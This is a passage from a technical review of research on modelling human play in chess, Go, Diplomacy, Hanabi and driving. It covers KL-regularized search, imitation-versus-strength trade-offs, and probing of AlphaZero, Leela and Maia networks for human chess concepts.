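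*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) instead represents each player by a set of numbers that Maia-2 takes as input in place of a rating. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) reports that this method can model a new person from as few as 20 games by starting from players with similar habits.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette modelled 16 chess champions and found that adding search made the models worse at predicting a champion's individual moves but brought their overall mix of moves closer to the champion's. Adapting Maia-2 to each champion raised average accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%, and adding search cut it to 26.3%. To compare the overall mix, they sorted moves into a 15-by-15 grid according to how the board looked before and after, and scored the difference between the champion's distribution and the model's from 0 (identical)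 to 1 (nothing in common). Search lowered this score from 0.141 to 0.101, compared with 0.046 for a champion's own held-out games.

Sogliuzzo and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is not enough to judge style. Their alternative measure pools moves from all positions, which is a serious weakness because a model could play the right mix of moves overall while choosing the wrong one in almost every position. They also acknowledge that search may improve the score simply by smoothing the distribution. This is too little evidence to call a method more faithful to the player when it lowers accuracy by 19 points.

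*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) instead tested whether models of two people play each other as the real people do. Hanna modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against players outside the group. The models then played one another, and Hanna compared the results with 1,609 real games among the eight, all excluded from the models' training data.

Of the two main methods, one mainly brought the proportions of wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones, and the other mainly improved the choice of openings. To check that the second method had learned about specific people, Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight players, and the correct assignment matched the real openings best. The models' strength came partly from Stockfish, whose evaluations they all used to avoid poor moves. A network trained on players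 of all levels would otherwise make more poor moves than a grandmaster does.

### Human-trained networks in Go

Go researchers first trained networks on human moves to make programs stronger. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) argues that programs of the time relied on simulating thousands of future positions and lacked the pattern recognition that experts use. Training networks to predict expert moves was a way to add that pattern recognition, and the first AlphaGo later did the same. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) treats predicting human moves as a goal in itself and finds that a suitable form of search improves a network trained on professional games.

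KataGo now has a network trained on human games alongside its self-trained ones. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a single network that covers all levels, as Maia-2 does in chess. It takes the players' ranks and the date of the game as inputs.

Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues used this network to estimate how strong a player is. For each move, they recorded how likely players at each of ten levels would be to play it, from 10 kyu (a weak amateur) to 9 dan (the top rank). They combined these probabilities with a separate strength score and the self-trained KataGo's estimate of how many points each move lost. From 20 games, the method placed players in the correct rank group, out of 11, 91.7% of the time.

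Without the human-trained network's probabilities, this fell to 86.4%. Leaving out the points lost made little difference (91.9%). This agrees with the finding from Maia that players at different levels differ in which moves they choose, and not only in how many errors they make. It doesn't show that mistakes are irrelevant to skill, because the strength score may already have contained most of the information about lost points.

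Kuboki and colleagues found that the network's 1-dan predictions clearly separated 8-dan from 9-dan players, because the strongest players more often chose moves that a 1-dan player would be unlikely to make. The network's 7-dan predictions often failed to separate the two groups, even though 7-dan is closer to their strength.

### What accuracy leaves out

A model can match a person's move without reaching it in the same way. Maia doesn't look ahead, while people often calculate several moves deep. In positions that require calculation, a model without search may choose the right move because it resembles good moves in similar positions, but fail when the resemblance is misleading.

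Allie's developers tested it against real opponents, setting it to play at each opponent's level and choose moves without search. It was about as strong as players rated below 2100, but it scored only 11% against those above 2400. If it had played like them, it would have scored about 50%. As in Go, a few bad moves can decide a game while hardly affecting a model's accuracy at predicting human moves.

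Players who faced Allie complained about its late-game blunders, even though its accuracy at predicting human moves was highest at the end of games. They knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced what they noticed. Allie's developers suggest a proper Turing test, in which players would not know whether their opponent was human.

A network can also match a human mistake without having learned human habits. A person may miss a reply that refutes a move because they did not look far enough ahead, and a network without search may miss it because it can't look ahead. The differences between Maia's versions are better evidence of learned habits. None of them searches, so when the 1100 version predicts a tempting error and the 1900 version predicts the correct move, the difference must come from the games they learned from.

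The main chess models also all learned from a narrow sample of players, those on Lichess, and mostly from their fast games. In the UniMaia tests on over-the-board games from 2020 to 2024, the nearest version of Maia matched 48.6% of moves and Leela's network alone matched 47.7%. On Lichess blitz positions, the same two models matched 50.4% and 41.3%. Maia's training data included no players rated above 1999, so it was at a disadvantage if the over-the-board players were stronger. Even so, how far a self-trained network seems from human play depends heavily on which humans it is compared with.

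Maia-2's accuracy drops similarly, from about 54% of moves by Lichess players rated above 2000 to 45% of moves by the champions Sogliuzzo and colleagues studied. The two tests may have selected positions differently, and the champions were far stronger and played in earlier periods. Allie's developers expect slow games to remain hard to model because the great majority of online games are fast.

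## Making an engine stronger while keeping it close to human play

People look ahead when they play chess, so a model of human players should arguably predict them better if it looks ahead too, but the evidence conflicts. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that ten simulations of tree search lowered Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues ran 50 simulations per move on the same Maia networks and found that the program predicted human moves better and played much more strongly.

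The most likely reason is the setting of k, the constant that controls how much the search favours the policy network's moves over those with the highest average evaluation, Q. Maia's policy network predicts human moves, so a larger k keeps the search closer to what people would play. Jacob and colleagues attribute the earlier result to the use of parameters from a standard engine, which is designed only to win. When they varied k, the accuracy of Maia 1100 rose from 51.1% to 51.3% at k = 5 but fell to 47.4% at k = 0.5.

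### Trading value against likeness

The general idea is to let a program look for better moves but charge it for departing from human play. The charge uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is also common in language-model training:

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a))

Here τ(a) is the probability that a human-imitation model gives to move a, π(a) is the program's probability, and the sum runs over all legal moves. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the program often plays moves that people rarely play. It is not symmetric, so D(τ‖π) generally has a different value.

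The program then chooses the π that maximises

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · D(π‖τ)

The first term is the expected value of the program's move, and λ is the price of being unlike a human. Raising π(a) slightly changes the total at a rate of Q(a) − λ · log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ. At the best π, this rate must be the same for every move, because otherwise shifting a little probability from a move with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase the total. So log(π(a)/τ(a)) must equal Q(a)/λ plus a constant shared by all moves, which gives

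π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

The program multiplies each move's human probability by a factor that grows with the move's evaluation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one move's evaluation exceeds another's by λ, the ratio of its probability to the other's becomes about 2.7 times the human ratio.

Suppose that people choose move A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that the evaluations are 0, 0.2 and 0.5.

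| Policy | A | B | C | Expected value | KL divergence from human policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 1.58 |

At λ = 0.5, the program's first choice is still the most popular move, so its move-matching accuracy in this position doesn't change. But it plays the best move twice as often as people do. At λ = 0.1, it is much stronger but plays much less like people. Its first choice is a move that only one person in ten would play, so its accuracy here drops from 60% to 10%.

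A network that doesn't look ahead may miss a tactic that most strong players would see. Giving more probability to the better move then makes the prediction of human play more accurate. If τ matched human choices exactly, making the engine stronger in this way would always make it less like human players.

Tree search does not compute this formula, but its visit counts approximately solve a closely related problem, as Grill and colleagues showed in 2020. Jacob and colleagues draw on this result. The related problem uses the divergence in the other direction, D(τ‖π), and its λ is roughly k/√N after N simulations. With 50 simulations, k = 2 gives a λ of about 0.3, and k = 0.5 gives about 0.07.

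This makes k a good explanation for the conflicting results, but probably not a complete one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg do not report the value they used. The largest fall Jacob and colleagues found was 3.7 points, not 5 to 10. Because λ shrinks as N grows, Maia's accuracy should also have kept falling with further simulations, but it did not. The two searches may also have treated untried moves differently, which could matter because most moves remain untried after only ten simulations. Some programs count an untried move as lost, while others give it the average evaluation of the position.

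### Results in chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues tested three Maia networks, each on games by players at the level it was trained on. They also tested a Go network they had trained on about 73,000 professional games. The last two columns of the table show how each network scored with search against the same network without search, counting a draw as half a point.

| k | Maia 1100 accuracy | Maia 1500 accuracy | Maia 1900 accuracy | Go accuracy | Maia 1900 score | Go score |
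|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% | – | – |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% | 94.4% | 96.4% |

At k = 1, Maia 1900 and the Go network scored over 90% against their versions without search and still predicted human moves slightly better than those versions did. A score of 92.2% corresponds to a gap of about 430 Elo points. Both sides sampled moves from their own probabilities, which makes occasional blunders likely, but the scores at k = 1 were almost the same when both concentrated on their most probable moves. The evaluations came from networks trained on human games, so the programs gained this strength without learning from an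 engine.

The gains in prediction are much smaller, at most 1.1 points for Maia 1900 and 0.7 for Go. A human-imitation model can therefore gain hundreds of Elo points without becoming less human by this measure. Self-play had not produced the same combination of strength and human-like play. Three self-trained KataGo networks, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman, matched only about 35% to 43% of professional moves.

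Search helped most with the players who probably calculate most. It added 0.2 points for players rated 1100 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. For the 1900 group, the gain rose from 0.8 points in three-minute games to 2.2 in games with 15 minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move, although the 2.2 figure has a standard error of about 0.6.

Search also improved the predicted probabilities overall, not only the first choice. The average negative log-likelihood of the human move fell from 1.440 to 1.418 for Maia 1900 and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go. For this test, Jacob and colleagues calculated the probabilities from the search's evaluations instead of its visit counts, because a short search may never visit the move the human played.

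### Allie's search against human opponents

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* tested its engine, Allie, against people, which Jacob and colleagues did not do with their programs. Allie's adaptive search runs simulations in proportion to how long it predicts a human would think, averaging 50 per move. The paper compared this with a fixed 50 simulations per move and with no search, as part of a study of 7,483 online games against 2,412 players.

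They grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and measured the gap between Allie's performance rating and its opponents' average rating. A program that always plays at its opponent's level would have a gap of zero.

| Version | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 | 351 | 2136 |
| Fixed search | 80 | 166 | 2318 |
| Adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 2528 |

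Adaptive search corrected most of Allie's weakness against strong players but made Allie slightly too strong for weak ones. Against players rated 1100, Allie performed at 1196 with adaptive search and 1134 without it.

Allie's developers conclude that humanlike reasoning in critical positions helps a program reach expert level. But adaptive and fixed search each raised Allie's move-matching accuracy by only 0.2 points, so adaptive search was no better at predicting moves overall. People probably think longest in positions where calculation matters most, so running more simulations there could strengthen a program without making its reasoning more human.

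A better network without search, Maia-3 by Monroe and colleagues, has since improved prediction more than search did.

### Games that require cooperation

In chess, imitating human habits helps a program win only if those habits are good. In a game that requires cooperation, a player also benefits from doing what the other players expect. Jacob and colleagues tested the penalty in two such games.

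In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe but need one another's support to advance. The researchers used a version without conversation, in which players can signal their intentions only through their orders. Everyone moves at once, so ordinary tree search does not work. Their algorithm instead simulates each turn many times, updating every player's policy with a version of the formula above.

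With λ = 0.1, this agent predicted human orders as well as the imitation model did. It averaged 21.1% of the points against six copies of that model, where an equally strong player would average 14.3%. With a lighter penalty, λ = 0.001, it was both stronger and more human than search without a penalty, averaging 52.7% of the points compared with about 46% and predicting human orders about six percentage points better.

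Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The imitation model predicted 63.6% of human actions and averaged 8.8 points out of 25 when two copies played together. Search without a penalty predicted 25.3% and averaged 20.2 points, while search with λ = 2 predicted 62.4% and averaged 21.6.

The penalty probably helps because each copy searches on the assumption that its partner will follow the imitation model, and the penalty makes that assumption more accurate. Much of the imitation model's low score came from drawing actions at random, since it averaged 19.7 when it always took its most probable action. These games were between programs, so they do not show how well any of the programs would cooperate with people.

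### Keeping the penalty during training

All of these programs add search to a trained human-imitation model when they play. The model's weights never change, so every search starts from the same human-like policy. But in self-play training, the network learns to copy the results of its search, and the next search starts from the updated network.

Small departures can then accumulate. If the evaluations stayed fixed, applying the formula n times, each time to the previous result, would be equivalent to dividing λ by n. In the example above, five rounds at λ = 0.5 would turn the human probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% into 3%, 13% and 84%. The results for search at play time therefore don't show that long self-play from a human starting point would stay close to human play. Training has to keep penalising distance from the original human policy to prevent this drift.

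According to Jacob and colleagues, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, started from networks trained on human games and was penalized during self-play for diverging from them (a KL penalty). Its developers used the penalty to help the program explore and to keep its strategies diverse, not to model people.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such a penalty prevents drift. Its agent, Diplodocus, trained by self-play with a penalty for departing from a fixed human policy. Two comparison agents trained without a penalty, one starting from random weights and the other from human-trained weights, and both moved away from human play as training went on. The version of Diplodocus with the heavier penalty became much stronger while still predicting human moves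 well.

A human starting point was thus not enough to keep an agent's play human in Diplomacy. This may not hold as strongly in chess or Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play is safe against any opponent. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that cooperation can rest on many different conventions, and self-play won't necessarily lead to the ones people use.

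They also entered their agents in a 200-game tournament. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. The more heavily penalised Diplodocus averaged 27% of the points, and the agent trained from random weights averaged 13%. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players.

Three expert players then reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the most human-like, and one called it "a boring human, but a human nonetheless". They agreed less about strength. One rated the more lightly penalised version exceptional and another very weak, though they had seen different games.

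Researchers have also used the penalty to train simulated drivers, which also need to follow people's conventions. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) added it to a standard reinforcement learning method. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used far more training, with 20 billion steps of self-play starting from random weights. Its human policy came from only 30 minutes of recorded driving.

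In tests among replayed human traffic, the penalty reduced the program's at-fault collision rate from 2.1% to 0.7%. Using 30 hours of driving data instead of 30 minutes did not lower this rate further. The replayed drivers could not react to the program's car, however, so the test measures only part of what coordinating with people involves. The penalty also raised the rate at which the car left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%.

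## Human chess concepts inside self-trained networks

An engine that matches a human move might do so because its network computes something like king safety, or for reasons no chess player would recognise. To investigate this in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's network for about 200 human chess concepts. They found many of them, although the network had never seen a human game.

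### How a probe reads a concept

One simple concept is the bishop pair, meaning a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop. Its value, c, is 1 if the player to move has both and 0 otherwise. Other concepts, such as the difference in pawn count or a score for piece mobility, can take many values.

McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation formula. They wrote another 116, covering forks, pins, open files and many features of pawn structure.

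AlphaZero's network passes the board through 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers called activations. A probe is a simple model trained to calculate a concept from the activations of one layer at one checkpoint. If z stands for those activations, the probe's output is

g(z) = w · z + b

where w contains one weight for each activation and b is a constant. For yes/no concepts, the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) then converts the output into a probability. Training chooses w and b to minimise

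(1/N) · Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ · Σ |wᵢ|

The first term is the average squared error over N positions. The second is a penalty of strength λ that makes the probe sparse by pushing most of its weights to zero, so it has to rely on a small share of the activations. Training the probe doesn't change the network.

Suppose one activation equals 1 when the player has a light-squared bishop, and another equals 1 when the player has a dark-squared bishop. A probe with a weight of 10 on each and b = −15 gives σ(5), or 99.3%, when the player has both, and σ(−5), or 0.7%, when the player has only one. A probe could also detect the pair from the raw board by giving a weight of 10 to a bishop on each of the 64 squares, but the penalty on its weights would be 32 times as large. A sparse probe therefore works better on layers where the network has already gathered the information into a few activations.

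For the same reason, the probe has to be simple. A powerful probe could compute the concept itself from the positions of the pieces, so its success would reveal little about the network.

McGrath and colleagues used positions from 100,000 human games. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. For concepts with many values, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ (cₙ − g(zₙ))² / Σ (cₙ − c̄)²

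where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes/no concepts, the test set contained equal numbers of both answers, and the score is twice the accuracy minus one. Guessing therefore scores 0, and an accuracy of 90% scores 0.8.

Some concepts are easy to read from the board, so McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw input and on a network with its initial random weights, for comparison. To check the method, they trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere. The test positions were the same for every checkpoint, so a change in score between checkpoints has to come from a change in the network.

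The board position already determines every concept, so a high score means only that the network has put this information into a form that a simple probe can read.

### What became readable during training

Scores for many concepts stayed low in every layer until about training step 32,000 of one million, then rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. A second training run starting from different random weights gave very similar results.

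One of the concepts was Stockfish 8's total score, which combines all the terms in its formula. Probes could barely predict it from the network's activations before 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps onward, the probes' r² was above 0.75 after ten layers, and it stopped rising at about 128,000 steps. Through self-play, the network had learned something close to an evaluation that people had written by hand.

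Some of this agreement comes from counting pieces. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023), material accounted for about 57% of the variation in the handwritten evaluation of a later Stockfish version. The two studies used different positions and versions of Stockfish, but the r² of 0.75 for AlphaZero's network suggests that its agreement with Stockfish extends beyond material.

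The network also encoded some consequences of future moves. Probes could detect whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn, with greater accuracy in later layers. Encoding such consequences can help reduce the training loss, because the network is trained to predict the moves that a search would favour.

The network's structure explains part of the gradual rise across layers. Each layer combines information only from nearby squares, so it takes several layers to establish that a bishop attacks a piece on the far side of the board.

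McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. The network appeared to take the capture into account. Stockfish's formula can leave it out because Stockfish keeps searching until the exchange is over.

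Some concepts never became readable to a sparse probe, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns. One example is how many of a player's pawns stand on the same colour of square as the player's only bishop, which matters to people because those pawns block the bishop. This is only weak evidence that AlphaZero ignores these concepts. Pawns usually outnumber any other kind of piece, so information about them may be spread over more activations than a sparse probe can use.

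The list of concepts also limits what the probes can find. Scores mostly stopped rising halfway through the network, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing things not on the list. McGrath and colleagues broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using human concepts. They recognised some, such as a count of the opponent's pieces that could move to each square, but could not explain most of those in later layers. A later study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looks in those layers for concepts that are new to humans.

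Outside researchers can't check these results directly without AlphaZero's weights, so most have probed other networks. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) proposes running similar experiments on a form of chess that requires less compute.

### Why some concepts fade

Some concepts became less readable after a certain point. In the well-trained network, the scores for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance terms peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. (Imbalance covers combinations of pieces, including the bishop pair.)

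Two of these also became harder to read from the network as training went on. For Stockfish's material score, this happened in the later layers after about 100,000 steps. The threats score became easier to read as AlphaZero got stronger, and then harder. These are the study's clearest signs that self-play first led toward human concepts and then away from them, but a score can become harder to read for several reasons.

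The network may use a concept and then discard it. An early layer could compute which pieces are under attack, and later layers could use this to choose a move without keeping it. This is consistent with the result for Stockfish's imbalance term, which probes could not read from the last layer. The term also contributed almost nothing when McGrath and colleagues used several Stockfish terms to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position.

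When a linear probe gets worse at detecting a concept, the network may still hold the information in a form the probe can't read. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, showed this with a small network that compressed a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstructed it. As the network trained, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at telling whether White had a queen. Yet the reconstructed board contained this information, so the 32 numbers must have contained it too. A more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, followed the true trend much better.

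The network may also judge positions differently from Stockfish, which is the most likely explanation for the material result. McGrath and colleagues also probed for a simple count in which a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The difference between the two players' totals became more readable in later layers. Stockfish's material score, by contrast, includes adjustments that depend on the position, according to the study's fuller preprint (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021). The later layers therefore still contained information about who had more material, but apparently not Stockfish's way of valuing it.

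The same may be true of threats. Probes could detect specific threats, such as a possible capture of the queen, more accurately than they could predict Stockfish's overall threats score. That score depends on how much Stockfish's programmers thought each kind of threat was worth, so a network could detect the same threats but weigh them differently.

Pálsson and Björnsson's 2023 study of Stockfish shows that a formula can be a poor measure of the concept it stands for. They compared version 14.1's handwritten evaluation with the neural network that had largely replaced it. A weighted sum of the handwritten terms explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. King safety, as the formula defines it, accounted for about 9% of the variation in the handwritten evaluation but only 2% in the network's.

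When Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions in which the network and the handwritten formula favoured opposite sides, however, they found that the network assessed attacks on the king more realistically, while the formula often exaggerated them. A strong human player might well agree with the network. An engine that agrees less with a handwritten concept may therefore have moved away from a programmer's approximation without moving away from human understanding.

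### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

The main objection to probing is that a network may contain information without using it. A probe may also detect something that only tends to accompany the concept. For example, if kings are usually safer after the queens are exchanged, a probe for king safety could be partly detecting whether the queens are still on the board. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

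Researchers can test whether an engine plays as though it uses a concept. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, did this with an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and try to build a chain across the board. They studied nine patterns known to Hex players. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces.

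Lovering and colleagues probed 21 checkpoints for each pattern. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained new probes. This preserved the information on the boards but made the patterns meaningless in Hex. The probes did better on the real boards, so the network had learned something about the patterns themselves.

They then built 100 test boards for each pattern. In the bridge test, the opponent attacks the bridge, and the program loses unless it fills the other cell. By the end of training, the program passed the tests for every pattern that helps a player connect pieces.

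The program did less well with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. Human players learn not to waste moves there, but the program still wasted them in about 25% of the tests. Probes also detected this concept less accurately than most of the others. Lovering and colleagues suggest that nothing discourages the program from wasting a move if doing so doesn't change who wins. Self-play may therefore fail to teach a human concept when ignoring it doesn't affect the result.

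The program began to pass the tests before the concepts became more readable in its network. The full program, with search, also improved before the policy network did. This is expected because the network learns from the search.

Lovering and colleagues' probes and behavioural tests support each other, but they do not prove that the program uses the information the probes detect. The researchers did not test whether the program plays a pattern badly on the same boards where its network fails to represent that pattern.

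Changing a network's activations provides more direct evidence. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this to test whether Leela's policy network looks ahead without tree search. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, according to a follow-up study, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025).

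The researchers use activation patching. They run the network on a position and on a slightly altered version of it. They then copy the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run and measure how much the probability of the correct move drops. A large drop means the network was relying on information stored at that square.

Squares where pieces would land on certain future moves had unusually large effects. It is not obvious why a network that responded only to familiar patterns in the current position would depend on these squares. Jenner and colleagues therefore showed that the network uses information about future moves, which a probe alone could not have shown.

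They chose puzzles that have a single best line and are hard to solve without looking ahead. Their result does not establish how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, or whether it uses concepts such as king safety. Looking ahead is also not unique to humans, since handwritten engines do it too.

Information that affects a network's calculations may still not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same tests to puzzles that the network solves in its intermediate layers but gets wrong in its final output. It concludes that learned preferences for certain moves override the look-ahead.

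### How much each concept matters

Pálsson and Björnsson's 2024 study tested whether concepts that are easy to read from a network are also important for playing well. They trained versions of Stockfish's neural network, each on data without any positions containing a particular concept. Each version then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the data. The loss in Elo rating shows roughly how much the missing positions contributed.

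| Positions removed from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

Each figure has a margin of error of three to four points. The last concept has no known importance in chess, and removing it had no clear effect.

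Probes detected the bishop pair and the pair of knights about equally well, but losing the bishop pair positions lowered performance by twice as many points as losing the knight pair positions. This agrees with human chess theory, which values the bishop pair much more highly. A linear probe on the normal network would not have shown this difference.

Across all six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the number of points lost was 0.69. The best method, which measured how much the more flexible probe's accuracy fell when the concept was absent from training, had a correlation of 0.92. Six concepts are too few to establish either figure precisely, and removing positions may also remove other useful lessons. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that the concepts a probe can detect are the ones important to an engine's play.

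These results do not undermine McGrath and colleagues' finding that human concepts become readable through self-play, but they limit what we can conclude from it. For example, king safety could be easier to read than pawn structure without being more important to AlphaZero's play.

### Concepts in networks trained on human games

Networks that imitate people also contain readable chess concepts. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* applies similar methods to networks trained to play like humans at different skill levels. Many concepts are more readable in networks that imitate stronger players. Simple concepts are most readable in early layers, while complex ones appear in later layers.

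Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Maia-2, a single network that takes players' ratings as inputs, but only for some concepts. The rating affected how well the overall evaluation of a position could be read from the network, but not how well concepts they considered independent of skill could be read.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined Maia-2 in positions where it blunders when given a low rating but finds the best move when given a high one. They probed for 172 yes/no concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes' average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by less than one percentage point between ratings. The network represented the relevant facts about the board almost equally well whether or not it was about to blunder.

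Maia-2's design makes this less surprising. It extracts board features before it takes the players' ratings into account, so the ratings affect only how later parts of the network combine those features. Separate networks trained on weak and strong players could differ more. The type of concept probably matters too, because whether a queen is under attack is a fact, while the evaluation of a whole position is a judgement.

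Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which converts Maia-2's activations into moves. For the lowest ratings, this raised the share of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move from 14.4% to 82.8%. The activations therefore already contained the information needed to find most of the best moves.

Jiao and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each concept, using the correct moves as targets, and each layer performed much worse on positions involving other concepts. The retrained layers may therefore have learned some chess themselves. To test the explanation another way, the researchers strengthened activation patterns associated with the relevant concept, without retraining Maia-2. Accuracy for the lowest ratings rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random patterns. This is good evidence that the concepts can influence Maia-2's moves but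 have too little influence at low ratings.

Others have begun to trace single concepts through these networks. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, a series of LessWrong posts, examines how Maia-3 finds knight forks, moves in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. The first post reports that the network's preference for such a move appears abruptly after the attention step in its fifth block. The author calls this evidence correlational and leaves the causal tests to later posts.

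### Concepts in unfamiliar positions

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes still work when the position looks unfamiliar. They probed a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster strength without search, looking for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is well placed and hard to drive away).

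The positions came from ordinary chess and from Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in a random order. Memorised openings are of little use in Chess960, but the same strategic ideas apply.

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Probe trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

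These figures come from the most accurate of their three kinds of probe. Accuracy reached 85% in early layers but was typically 50% to 65% in layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that AI systems develop "increasingly alien intelligence" as they optimise for performance.

The evidence does not support so broad a conclusion. The test covered one finished network, so accuracy fell from earlier to later layers, not over the course of training. McGrath and colleagues found similar falls for some concepts in AlphaZero. By the later layers, a network may have finished using a concept or may encode it differently.

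The lower accuracy on Chess960 could also be due to a weakness in the probes. A probe trained on ordinary positions may rely on features that usually accompany a concept there but not in Chess960, so its accuracy could fall even if the network represents the concept equally well in both. The data included only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept. The most flexible probe, which had access to all of a layer's activations, was usually the least accurate, which suggests that it had too few examples to learn from.

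### Do human-trained networks hold more human concepts?

None of these studies can show whether networks trained on human games contain more human concepts than self-trained ones. A fair test would probe two networks of the same design, one trained on human games and the other by self-play, for the same concepts in the same positions. The 96% accuracy for Maia-2 can't be compared with an r² of 0.75 for AlphaZero, because the concepts, positions and scoring methods all differ.

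Indirect evidence suggests that the difference may be small. Many concepts are easier to read in networks that imitate stronger human players than in those that imitate weaker ones, so readability seems to depend at least partly on skill, which self-play also produces. The UniMaia experiments also suggest a small difference, since a Leela network with fixed weights needed relatively little additional training to predict human moves well.

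Maia-2 represents the same threats equally well whether it is given a low rating or a high one, but it plays different moves. A self-trained engine could likewise represent most of what a human player notices and still choose different moves from that player.

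## The order in which self-play discovers what humans know

The order in which an engine learns a game through self-play can be compared with the order in which a beginner learns it and the order in which players worked it out over centuries. AlphaZero learned the main ideas of chess in roughly the order a beginner does, but its choice of first moves developed in the opposite direction from recorded human play. In Go, AlphaGo Zero started out much like a beginner but was slow to learn one of a beginner's first lessons.

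### Which concepts AlphaZero's evaluation follows

Probes show what information a network contains, but not whether it affects the network's evaluation of a position. McGrath and colleagues therefore also worked in the other direction. They took the values of several human concepts in a position and tried to predict v, AlphaZero's estimate of the result, with the formula

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

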